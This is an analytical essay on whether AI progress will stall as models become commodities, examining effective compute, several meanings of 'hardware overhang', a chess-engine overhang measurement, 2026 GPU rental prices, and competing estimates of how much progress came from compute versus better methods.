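# Hardware overhang and the argument that AI progress will stall as models become commodities

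## The argument and the ideas it rests on

People who make the commoditisation argument expect artificial intelligence (AI) to improve more slowly than it has so far, for reasons partly technical and partly commercial. In their account, developers have made progress mainly by building ever larger models, and each increase in size now brings a smaller improvement than the last. Rival models become more alike, customers choose between them on price, and developers can no longer earn enough to pay for the next increase. Money and effort then move to products that use the models. A related idea, hardware overhang, is that chips bought before a slowdown would still be there when somebody found a better way to use them, and progress might then resume with a jump.

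Tunguz (2026), in *A Change in AI Strategy*, supports the commercial half of the forecast, suggesting that models may have just become commodities. He recalls a debate in early 2025 over whether AI companies would become like airlines, with high costs, thin margins and little difference between sellers. Tunguz is a venture capitalist, so he has a financial interest in where the profits go.

### Models, compute and loss

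An AI model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from data rather than following hand-written rules. It consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them over a vast number of examples until the outputs improve. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into stages. In pre-training, developers train the model on large amounts of text, images or sound for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they adapt it to particular uses, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems.

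Training a model takes computing power, and so does each use of it afterward. Inference compute is the number of operations used to answer a question or carry out a task, and developers can deliberately increase it. "Reasoning" systems produce intermediate steps before a final answer, which takes more operations and improves results on hard problems in mathematics and programming. "More compute" can therefore mean a larger training run, more operations per question, or both, and anyone who argues from the growth of compute has to specify which.

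Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes its parameters so that anyone may download and run it. A company that sells access to another developer's open-weight model pays for inference but not for training, so its prices don't have to cover training. The application layer consists of products built on top of models, such as coding agents and legal assistants. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the boundary between models and applications with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

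Researchers usually measure how much a larger model improves by its loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. A model that gave each correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of 3 bits per token; at one in four, the loss would be 2 bits. A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that gives loss or another measure of performance as a function of compute. Bengio and colleagues caution that scaling laws are regularities in past results and may break down at scales nobody has tried.

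Loss also doesn't directly measure what customers buy. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish performance, which can be measured directly as loss, from capabilities, the real-world problems a model can solve. A capability may appear abruptly even though performance improves continuously. A forecaster who uses loss curves to predict company budgets therefore has to estimate both which capabilities a given loss will bring and what anyone will pay for them.

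### How money becomes effective compute

Pilz and colleagues describe how money turns into performance in two steps. Hardware price-performance determines the compute budget *b*, in operations, that an investment *i*, in dollars, buys: *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*). Algorithmic efficiency determines the performance *p* that this budget produces: *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Combining the two gives *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Chip designers keep improving *f*ₕ and AI researchers keep improving *f*ₐ, so the same money buys a better model each year.

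Algorithmic progress happens when researchers find ways to reach the same performance with less compute. It is convenient to treat this progress as extra hardware by measuring effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives a simple example. If each year's innovations halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance, effective compute doubles every year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which used the concept early on, combined cheaper chips, higher spending and better algorithms to estimate that effective compute for the largest AI experiments grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018.

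Suppose a developer spends $1 million on a training run when a dollar buys 10¹⁷ operations, so the run uses 10²³ operations. The growth factors for the following year come from the industry model in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025). The developer spends 3.57 times as much, better chips let each dollar buy 1.4 times as many operations, and better methods make each operation worth 2.8 of the old ones. These factors multiply, so the new run uses about 5 × 10²³ operations and has the effect of 1.4 × 10²⁴ of the old ones. A rival who spends $1 million in both years gains from the better chips and methods but not from a growing budget.

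| | Developer with a growing budget | Rival with a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | × 3.57 | × 1 |
| Operations per dollar | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Gain from better methods | × 2.8 | × 2.8 |
| Effective compute after one year | × 14 | × 3.9 |
| Effective compute after three years | × 2,700 | × 60 |

The rival's product is a fixed-budget model, which Gundlach and colleagues call "meek".

All three factors are historical estimates, and some are less certain than they look. Gundlach and colleagues inferred the spending factor by dividing the fivefold yearly growth in training compute between 2010 and 2022 by 1.4, their figure for hardware. The 2.8 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, who fitted a scaling law with a time trend to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a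 given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That interval corresponds to a yearly factor of 1.8 to 5.3, which would put the total between 9 and 26 instead of 14. Their estimate also leaves out improvements that developers make after pre-training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has slightly different central figures, about 1.3 for hardware and 3 for algorithms, but with those figures what a fixed budget buys still grows by a factor of 3.9 a year.

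### The five premises

With these terms in hand, the argument comes apart into five premises.

1. Most of the gains in capability so far came from more compute.
2. Each further multiplication of compute brings a smaller useful gain.
3. Cheaper models therefore catch up with the best and become interchangeable with them.
4. Companies that sell interchangeable models cannot pay for the next enlargement, so money moves to the application layer.
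5. When the growth of compute slows, the growth of capability slows.

Different writers supply different links, and accepting one commits nobody to the rest.

The "therefore" in premise 3 matters because cheaper training alone is not enough for the laggards to catch up, as Pilz and colleagues show. Rising efficiency has what they call an access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less each year and more developers can afford it. It also has a performance effect, in which every developer, including the leader, gets a better model for the same money. The followers reach last year's frontier while the leader moves ahead. For the gap to close, the leader's extra compute must bring smaller and smaller gains, which is premise 2, or performance must approach a ceiling. Gundlach and colleagues argue for convergence from diminishing returns.

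Models may also become interchangeable without converging. Asianet Newsable's *Global AI Market to Split into Two Tiers, Focus on ROI* reports on a note by the brokerage Bernstein, which argues that models become commodities once users find them good enough for their task. Someone who wants an AI system to book a hotel room gains nothing from one that can also do advanced research, so they choose on availability and price. On this view, a model can be a commodity in one market and a premium product in another. Bernstein expects coding, financial modelling and scientific research to still require frontier systems, so their makers could continue to charge for the extra capability.

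Premise 4 depends on the difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, observe that rival models are largely undifferentiated, that customers can switch cheaply, and that sellers can adjust prices freely. They expect competition under those conditions to push the price of inference towards its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more token. A seller charging that price recovers the cost of the chips and electricity used to produce each answer. Marginal cost excludes the training run, which the company paid for before it had any customers, so nothing is left to repay it or to finance a larger one.

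Narayanan and Kapur think the AI companies will probably survive by moving into applications themselves. So premise 4 contains two claims, that margins on models vanish and that the builders find no other money for training, and a critic could grant the first and deny the second. Bernstein's note adds another reason to spend less, which is that once a use is "solved", further research on it returns little. Developers could then choose to slow the growth of their training costs, and their profits would rise.

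The historical record in premise 1 supports the forecast in premise 5 only if methods do not start improving faster to make up for slower growth in compute. A slowdown could also happen without models becoming commodities. Bengio and colleagues describe the possibility that very large investments fail to bring in revenue. Companies would then cut spending, the roughly fivefold yearly growth in training compute would slow substantially, and further gains would depend more on algorithmic progress. This could happen even if every model were distinctive and the best were far ahead. Evidence that models are not converging would therefore weaken premise 3 without ruling out a slowdown.

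The claim about hardware overhang does not follow from the five premises. Writers use the term in several senses; here it means existing computing power that better software could use at once. Suppose that spending on larger models levels off and methods improve little for some years, while the data centres from the boom keep running. If somebody then finds a method that needs a tenth of the compute, developers can apply it to every chip they can free from other work, without waiting for construction. This has the effect of a tenfold increase in hardware, and progress that might have taken several years arrives in one step. But one can accept all five premises and still expect a gradual recovery, for instance if good methods tend to develop in small steps.

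### Three different conclusions

People draw three conclusions from this material and often fail to distinguish them. Frontier capability might stop rising, it might keep rising but more slowly, or it might rise much as before while the profits go to companies other than the model builders.

The 2030 scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which Bengio and colleagues include in their report, distinguish a stall from a slowdown. If progress stalls, AI capabilities in 2030 are largely the same as in the mid-2020s. The OECD compares this to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. If progress slows, scaling and new methods still bring smaller gains, but investors who see lower returns limit how far scaling can continue. The OECD compares this to the discovery of antibiotics, where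 a series of breakthroughs from the 1940s to the 1960s was followed by decades with fewer. In the remaining scenarios, progress continues at its recent rapid pace or accelerates.

The five premises imply a slowdown but not a stall. On the historical estimates above, if a developer's spending stopped growing, its effective compute would still rise 3.9-fold a year because of better chips and methods. To predict a stall, a forecaster must also assume either that chips and methods stop improving or that more effective compute no longer produces useful gains.

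The conclusion about profits requires much less than the conclusion that progress will stall. Jarry (2026), in *As AI Gets Cheaper, the Real Business Opportunity Is Shifting*, an opinion piece for business readers, argues for it without forecasting a slowdown. In that account, AI keeps becoming more capable, and the industry may create enormous value of which the model builders capture only a minor part. This requires only that models be interchangeable enough to drive down margins, as in premise 3 and the first half of premise 4. The returns to further compute and the pace of research matter only insofar as they explain why the models converged. Both conclusions have been illustrated with aviation. Tunguz compares AI companies to airlines, which have thin margins, while the OECD compares AI progress to that of airliners, which stopped getting faster. Evidence that AI companies have thin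 margins does not by itself show that their models have stopped improving.

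## What "hardware overhang" means

Writers on AI use "hardware overhang", or "compute overhang", for at least five different things, and an overhang can exist in one sense but not another. Zach Stein-Perlman asked some friends what the term meant and got several answers. In *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023), he advises people to define the term whenever they use it, or to drop it.

### Copies and training runs

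*Hardware overhang*, a reference page from the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, says an overhang exists if there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time somebody develops the software for one. Owners can switch that hardware to the new software, so many powerful systems would probably be running almost immediately after the first. If the software arrives while the hardware is still expensive, powerful systems remain rare for some time. Nick Bostrom uses the term in much the same way in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he gives a large stock of usable hardware as one reason to expect a fast transition from human-level AI to something far beyond it.

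Stein-Perlman thinks that if the term must have one meaning, it should concern training. By his definition, an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

The two senses of overhang can give very different figures. Suppose a developer's cluster of chips can perform 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, or about 1.2 × 10²⁰ a second, and the developer spends all 100 days training one model. If the finished model needs 10¹⁵ operations a second to run at a useful speed, the cluster can run about 116,000 copies of it on the day training ends. That is the overhang in the copies sense, counting only this cluster. If the developer could also afford a training run of 10²⁹ operations within a year, and obtain the chips for it, the overhang in the training sense would be a factor of 100.

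Neither number determines the other. A developer that had already built the largest cluster it could get would have no training overhang but could still run 116,000 copies of its model. A developer whose model needed 10²⁰ operations a second could run only one copy on the cluster, but might still be able to make its next training run a hundred times larger.

Some overhang in the copies sense is almost inevitable with present methods, because training a neural network takes far more computation than running it. The size of the overhang depends on how much computation the model uses per task. If a reasoning system uses 100 times as many operations on each task, the cluster completes a hundredth as many tasks in a day, so the number of copies overstates how much work they can do.

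### What firms could afford

In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Andy Jones (2020) compared the cost of GPT-3 with the budgets of large technology companies. OpenAI had just published the language model, which cost an estimated $5 million in computing, and Jones guessed at another $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment, a combined total he rounded to $100 billion. A $1 billion project would have taken about 1% of that. Jones concluded that existing technology budgets could support models 100 to 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 in the very near term, and he expected GPT-3 to set off projects at the lower end of that range within months.

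Jones named hardware supply as one possible obstacle. GPT-3 had needed chips worth about 1% of a quarter's data-centre sales at Nvidia, the main supplier, so several companies scaling up a hundredfold at once could have exhausted the supply. Much of the overhang he described was therefore money available to buy chips that still had to be made.

Jones also listed commoditisation, because a company that expected rivals to compete its profit away would hesitate to spend $1 billion on a model. He doubted that this mattered while models still had so much human work to take over. But beyond a thousandfold increase, as the cost of a single model rose from $1 billion towards $1 trillion, he thought commoditisation would become the binding constraint if governments left the matter to the market. Jones had therefore stated the fourth premise of the commoditisation argument by 2020, but he expected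 it to hold much later than its present supporters do.

Readers asked why Google had not already done what Jones described, since its researchers had invented the transformer, the design GPT-3 used. One commenter answered that Google's two AI laboratories did not believe scale alone would get them far, while OpenAI did. Two years later, a reply in the same discussion reported that both laboratories had moved a long way towards scaling. On this account, the overhang persisted because the laboratories doubted scaling, and it began to close when they changed their minds, with no new method needed.

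Jones was right that the money was available. In May 2026, Steve Newman wrote in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* that developing a leading model costs billions of dollars. But Jones was wrong about the timing. At the roughly fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Bengio and colleagues describe, a hundredfold increase takes almost three years.

### Whether "enough hardware" means anything

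The most common answer among Stein-Perlman's friends was that an overhang exists when the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI. He considers this definition useless. He argues that with arbitrarily good methods, one could train such a system on very little hardware, so the statement is almost certainly true but nothing follows from it. A claim that there is enough hardware is meaningful only if it specifies how good the methods are. He adds that a forecaster needs to know how much hardware a laboratory is using and how much it could use if it wanted, not the world's total supply.

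One reply under his post accepts this and redefines overhang in terms of probability. Researchers may be one or a few easy-to-find insights away from being able to build, with far less compute than the largest training runs to date, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. This is the algorithmic sense of overhang. The commenter admits it is fuzzy, because even somebody who knew every possible design would have to guess how long people will take to think of the good ones. But a government or a company would want to know how likely it is.

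Another comment distinguishes two kinds of overhang. An overhang before AGI means that somebody could invent an algorithm good enough for AGI before developers have scaled training as far as they can. The second kind comes after AGI, because the first AGI will probably use its compute badly. It is the gap between what that system can do and what a better design, found with AI's help, could do with the same training compute. The second kind could exist without the first if AGI arrived only after an all-out effort and then improved quickly.

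A third reader said he used the word to ask, among other things, whether a small group without access to the largest computing clusters could make a breakthrough, and whether controls on computing power could change the course of AI. Those are good questions, but he could ask them without using the word.

Stein-Perlman is right to object that a claim about sufficient hardware helps a forecaster only if it comes with an estimate of how soon the methods will arrive. Chess is one of the few fields where people can make that estimate in hindsight.

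### A measurement from chess

In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a forum user called hippke tested how much of that hardware a better program would have needed. Stockfish 8, a strong conventional chess engine, played some 10,000 games against slowed-down copies of itself and a series of older engines. To imitate a slower computer, hippke reduced the number of positions the program could examine, then used old benchmarks to match each level to the processors of a given year.

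Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them. Kasparov was rated about 2850. Stockfish reached that level with the computing power of a 100 MHz 486, a processor sold in personal computers in 1994. From this, hippke estimated the overhang in chess at two to three orders of magnitude in compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

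*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) rechecked the result the next year, using Stockfish speeds measured on old processors instead of general speed ratings. It moved the date when a home computer could have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997. Engines of the time reached that level on ordinary computers only in about 2006, which still left a gap of about ten years, though the first graph had implied closer to 15. The newer figure is closer to reality in hippke's own view.

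Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on a neural network, did worse than Stockfish on old machines. It reached a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, which Stockfish could match with about half the compute. That gap is small, but hippke found that the network's strength fell considerably faster as hardware got slower, and suspected that some old machines could not run the larger networks at all. A commenter on *Measuring hardware overhang* disagreed, saying that these machines could load a network one layer at a time and would only be slow. Memory also weakens the main result, because the test gave Stockfish a gigabyte, and almost no 486 had that much.

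The experiment shows that hardware can be capable, for a decade, of far more than anyone knows how to get from it. How much more depends on the machine, and good methods could do little for a very slow one. Halving the compute lowered Stockfish's rating by 14 points near the top of the range hippke tested and by 335 near the bottom.

The chess result is a poor guide to the size of any overhang in general AI. Chess has fixed rules and an exact measure of strength, and today's frontier models are neural networks, the kind of program for which the result was weaker. The test also leaves out the computing needed to find the method. Stockfish's developers check their changes by playing thousands of fast games on modern machines. A programmer in 1997 could have run the finished engine without having the means to develop it.

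The overhang in chess did not end in a jump either. The ratings of the best home-computer programs rose in a fairly straight line for decades, as hardware and methods improved together. Any field with algorithmic progress has an overhang of this kind, since a better method found next year would have worked on this year's chips. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute language models need for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a hundredfold gain takes about four and a half years, so it would be a shock only if it arrived much faster.

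### From overhang to shortage

Newman uses "overhang" more broadly than anyone else here, to include resources that other industries had built up and AI companies only had to draw on. He writes that before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to designs for AI. A vast amount of text was already digital, and most office work had moved onto computers, where software could access it.

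They have drawn on it heavily. Newman says the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022 and now doubles every seven months. Doubling at that rate throughout would have produced only about 170-fold growth by May 2026, so both figures can be right only if capacity grew faster in the early years. Demand has grown faster still, largely because of agents, programs that work on a task for minutes or hours at a time. Newman's evidence for a shortage is that AI providers are tightening usage limits, rents for old chips are rising, and AI is taking so much of the world's memory production that laptops and phones cost more. He cites one analyst's forecast that AI will use most DRAM (standard working memory) output in 2026 and 69% in 2027.

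The rents are the most informative of these, because old chips should get cheaper as better ones appear. Nvidia's H100 rented for about $4.70 an hour when it reached customers in 2023, according to the newsletter Latent Space, and the price fell as investors' money produced an oversupply. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 market participants, found that the price of one-year contracts rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. Two later EconoTimes reports, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), extend the record to the end of November.

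| Date | Measure | Dollars per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First rental rates (Latent Space) | about 4.70 |
| October 2025 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | 1.70 |
| March 2026 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | 2.35 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Completed rentals (EconoTimes) | 2.74 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Advertised rates (EconoTimes) | 3.53 |
| 28 November 2026 | Implied rental price (EconoTimes) | 2.95 |

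Only the two SemiAnalysis figures come from the same series, and the gap between the two October figures shows how much the choice of measure matters. By any of these measures, the chip costs more than it did a year earlier but less than when it was new. Prices for other chips rose more. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to which rents for the H200, a later chip, had risen 160% since January 2026, and even rents for the six-year-old A100 had risen.

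Demand explains only part of this. SemiAnalysis reports that contract prices for two kinds of memory were on course to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised prices by more than the extra cost, and some operators delayed or abandoned new installations, which kept chips off the rental market. Many of the sources also have a financial interest in high prices. SemiAnalysis sells market data and arranges some rentals, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies.

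By late November there were signs of spare computing capacity. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that new American export rules had cut off Chinese customers, so Asian data centres were trying to sell their unused capacity in the United States. One index showed the hourly rent for Nvidia's B300 falling from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19, compared with $4.55 a year earlier. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden "overhang of supply", using the word in the trader's sense of unsold stock. Rents had begun to slip in October, and Washington announced the new rules only about a week before the report, so the rules cannot explain most of the fall. A month or so of falling prices is weak evidence that the shortage is over, but the unsold Asian capacity shows how quickly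 idle chips can appear.

### Idle chips and busy chips

Those Asian data centres have hardware that is literally idle, and a new method could use it at almost no cost. Most chips in 2026 are busy, so diverting them means giving up the income from their current use, and rent is a fair measure of that income. At $2.95 an hour each, 100,000 H100s cost about $7 million a day, or $2.6 billion a year, before allowing for the effect of such a large order on the price.

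Rental contracts slow the diversion. SemiAnalysis finds that most rentals run for at least six months and that AI laboratories lock in large clusters for four or five years. An outsider with a better method would have to wait for leases to expire or buy them out. A laboratory that already held the chips could move them from serving customers to training, or from an old model to a new one, as soon as its managers decided to. In a shortage, then, the leading companies control most of the hardware that anyone could put to use immediately.

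Operators can adopt a more efficient method for work their chips already do without diverting chips from other uses. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in November that the price of tokens had fallen by nearly 60% since May, while some customers were renewing rentals of older chips at up to twice the original rate. At 40% of the old price, a chip has to produce two and a half times as many tokens to bring in the same money. Newer chips and a shift towards cheaper models explain part of the fall, so the gain from software can't be calculated from these figures alone. But they are what one would expect if operators were using up an algorithmic overhang month by month on hardware already running at full capacity.

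The shortage has therefore closed the overhang that Jones described, since a firm with billions to spend can no longer quickly buy chips with it. But the overhang in the copies sense has grown, because every new data centre adds hardware that could run a powerful system once somebody writes one. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg have argued that, because hardware accumulates in this way, a later breakthrough would have more abrupt effects.

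## How much past progress came from larger scale

The commoditisation argument assumes that most gains in capability came from more compute. This is hard to test because compute and methods improved together. A developer that trains with ten times the compute usually also has newer techniques and better data. Over the long run, compute seems to have contributed more than better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares a rise of seven orders of magnitude in training compute over about a decade with the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. By these figures, compute accounts for about 60% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Estimates for the years since 2022 disagree much more.

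### Reading methods as multiples of compute

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimate how much recent progress came from compute and how much from method. They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They corrected each score for guessing, then converted it to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. A corrected score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% about 1 and 88% about 2.

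They convert the scores because accuracy can't exceed 100%, so scores plotted against the logarithm of compute form an S-shaped curve. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the curve has this shape because a model needs many correct tokens in a row to answer a question, and its loss on each token falls as a power of compute.

Mertens and his co-authors then fitted this equation:

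log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Increasing compute tenfold adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer, which raises a score of 50% to 69%. The period effect is the gain shared by all developers from one release period to another. The developer effect is one company's average advantage, and the remainder is specific to the individual model.

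Dividing any of these effects by 0.79 and raising ten to the result converts it to a multiple of compute. The period effect for July 2024 to March 2025 is 0.69 relative to the first year of the data, so a developer in that first year would have needed 7.5 times the compute to match a similar model from the last period. Nearly all of this gain came by mid-2024, as the effect for the middle period was already 0.70.

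Developers differ by more than that. By the same conversion, Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Even within one company, after adjusting for release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th.

At the frontier, growth in compute mattered more than all of this. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%. The best in the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6% and used about 5,000 times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of frontier performance to compute. They also compared the smallest models from major developers that reached a score of 15%, and found that the compute needed had fallen 50-fold.

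| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Methods shared by all developers | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Shared methods add 0.7 in both columns. That is half of what the smaller model needed to make up for a 50-fold cut in compute, though it looks small next to a 5,000-fold increase. Repeating the analysis on a mathematics benchmark gave similar results, with an 11-fold gain from shared methods and 73% of the latest frontier score due to compute. But the high percentages apply only to the best models. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores.

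### Problems with the 5,000-fold figure

Frontier training compute grew far less than 5,000-fold in this period. At the roughly fivefold yearly growth that Bengio and colleagues describe, it would have grown 25-fold in two years. Llama 2 70B is too low a starting point for the comparison, because OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. tmychow writes in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* that GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

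The training compute of GPT-4.5, the end point of the comparison, is also uncertain because OpenAI hasn't published it. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate that works out to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A comment under *How to update if pre-training is dead* implies 3 to 6 × 10²⁶, about a tenth of that. With the lower figures and the same slope of 0.79, compute still accounts for 2.0 to 2.3 of the 2.5 points gained since Llama 2 70B.

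But the slope depends on which models the regression includes. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.47. With that slope and the lower estimates of GPT-4.5's compute, scale accounts for only about half the gain, and shared methods are worth a factor of about 50 instead of 7.5. The flatter slope could reflect smaller returns to compute, but errors in the estimates for closed models would also flatten it.

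The paper includes a check that leaves out the outside estimates, in which the best recent model is DeepSeek V3, with a score of 73.2%. The check attributes to scale 1.5 of the 1.8 rise calculated from the two scores. It uses a training compute of about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for V3, whereas the comment under *How to update if pre-training is dead* gives about 3 × 10²⁴ for a later reasoning model in the same family. The higher figure probably comes from the standard formula, which multiplies parameters by training tokens by six. V3 is a mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, so counting all of them greatly overstates the compute. With the lower figure and the original slope, scale explains about a quarter of the rise. A full re-estimate would also change the slope, so this isn't a replacement result, but the check can't settle how much of the rise came from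 scale.

### Catching up and moving ahead

The 50-fold saving for a fixed score and the modest role of methods at the frontier describe different kinds of progress. Aaron Scher calls the first kind catch-up in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). Researchers can observe it directly by noting the compute of the first model to reach a score and looking for later models that reached it with less. To measure progress at the frontier, they have to estimate, for example, how well the methods of 2023 would have performed with the compute of 2025. Nobody ran that experiment, so researchers extrapolate from smaller models.

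Developers who are catching up may well progress faster, because they know that a result is possible and can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model BERT and took 3% of the compute to train. Compute estimates usually leave out the larger model, so distillation looks like a big gain in efficiency even though someone had to train that model first.

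Measuring progress by the compute needed to match old results can also understate it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* reported that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, but noted that this figure leaves out the value of new capabilities. For some tasks, the older method would need an astronomical amount of compute or could never succeed, so the gain can't be usefully expressed as a multiple.

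In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale to measure frontier progress. To estimate the effect of compute alone, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation shared a training recipe. They subtracted this effect from the gains of frontier models and attributed the rest to better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, with a range from a factor of 1 (no progress) to 50.

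Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how much compute improves capability. If it has little effect, methods must explain more of the improvement. The first two Llama generations give rates of five and four, and the third gives 20. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, and the authors estimate that methods alone would have added 0.3 with compute held fixed. If these figures are right, methods supplied slightly more than half of recent frontier progress, which is hard to reconcile with the 80 to 90% that Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute.

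Scher instead took a series of benchmark scores and, for each, drew a line through the models that reached it with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. The median line implies that the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average implies nearly 60-fold. Individual lines range from about twofold to 30,000-fold, and some pass through very few models. His overall guess for the coming year is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the benchmark-combining study, objected that this spread shows the method is unreliable. He also said that newer models may be tuned to the benchmarks and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. He still agreed that threefold a year is too low for catch-up.

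The older figure of about threefold a year also has weaknesses. Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 and the 2025 studies, says the 2024 study assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could have inflated the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Ho guesses that progress is tenfold a year with post-training included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Some estimates agree only by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that of three well-known figures near threefold or fourfold a year, two concern training and the third concerns the cost of running models.

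### Gains that appear only at scale

All these calculations assume that a better method is equivalent to multiplying compute by a fixed factor. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by removing improvements one at a time from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it needed. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold. Including published estimates for other innovations brought the total to less than 100-fold at small scale, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 study.

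The missing gains appear to depend on scale. Many language models before the transformer used a design called long short-term memory (LSTM). The team trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes and found that the transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

This advantage grows with compute because of the scaling laws. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as *C*⁻ᵃ for the LSTM and *C*⁻ᵇ for the transformer, where *C* is compute and *b* is larger than *a*. To match an LSTM trained with *C*, the transformer needs compute proportional to *C* to the power *a*/*b*, so its advantage grows as *C* to the power 1 − *a*/*b*. If *a* were four-fifths of *b*, then even without any new inventions, a 100,000-fold increase in compute would make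 the advantage ten times larger.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to a typical large training run of 2023 and estimated a 352-fold advantage from the transformer. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text contributed a further factor of 3.7, and all other changes a factor of 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and the better rule, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. For a developer limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give for chips.

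The figure of 352 is uncertain. Anson Ho notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and a small error in either exponent would change the figure a lot. The 2024 study found that the exponents changed negligibly, but it inferred this from published results rather than from its own experiments.

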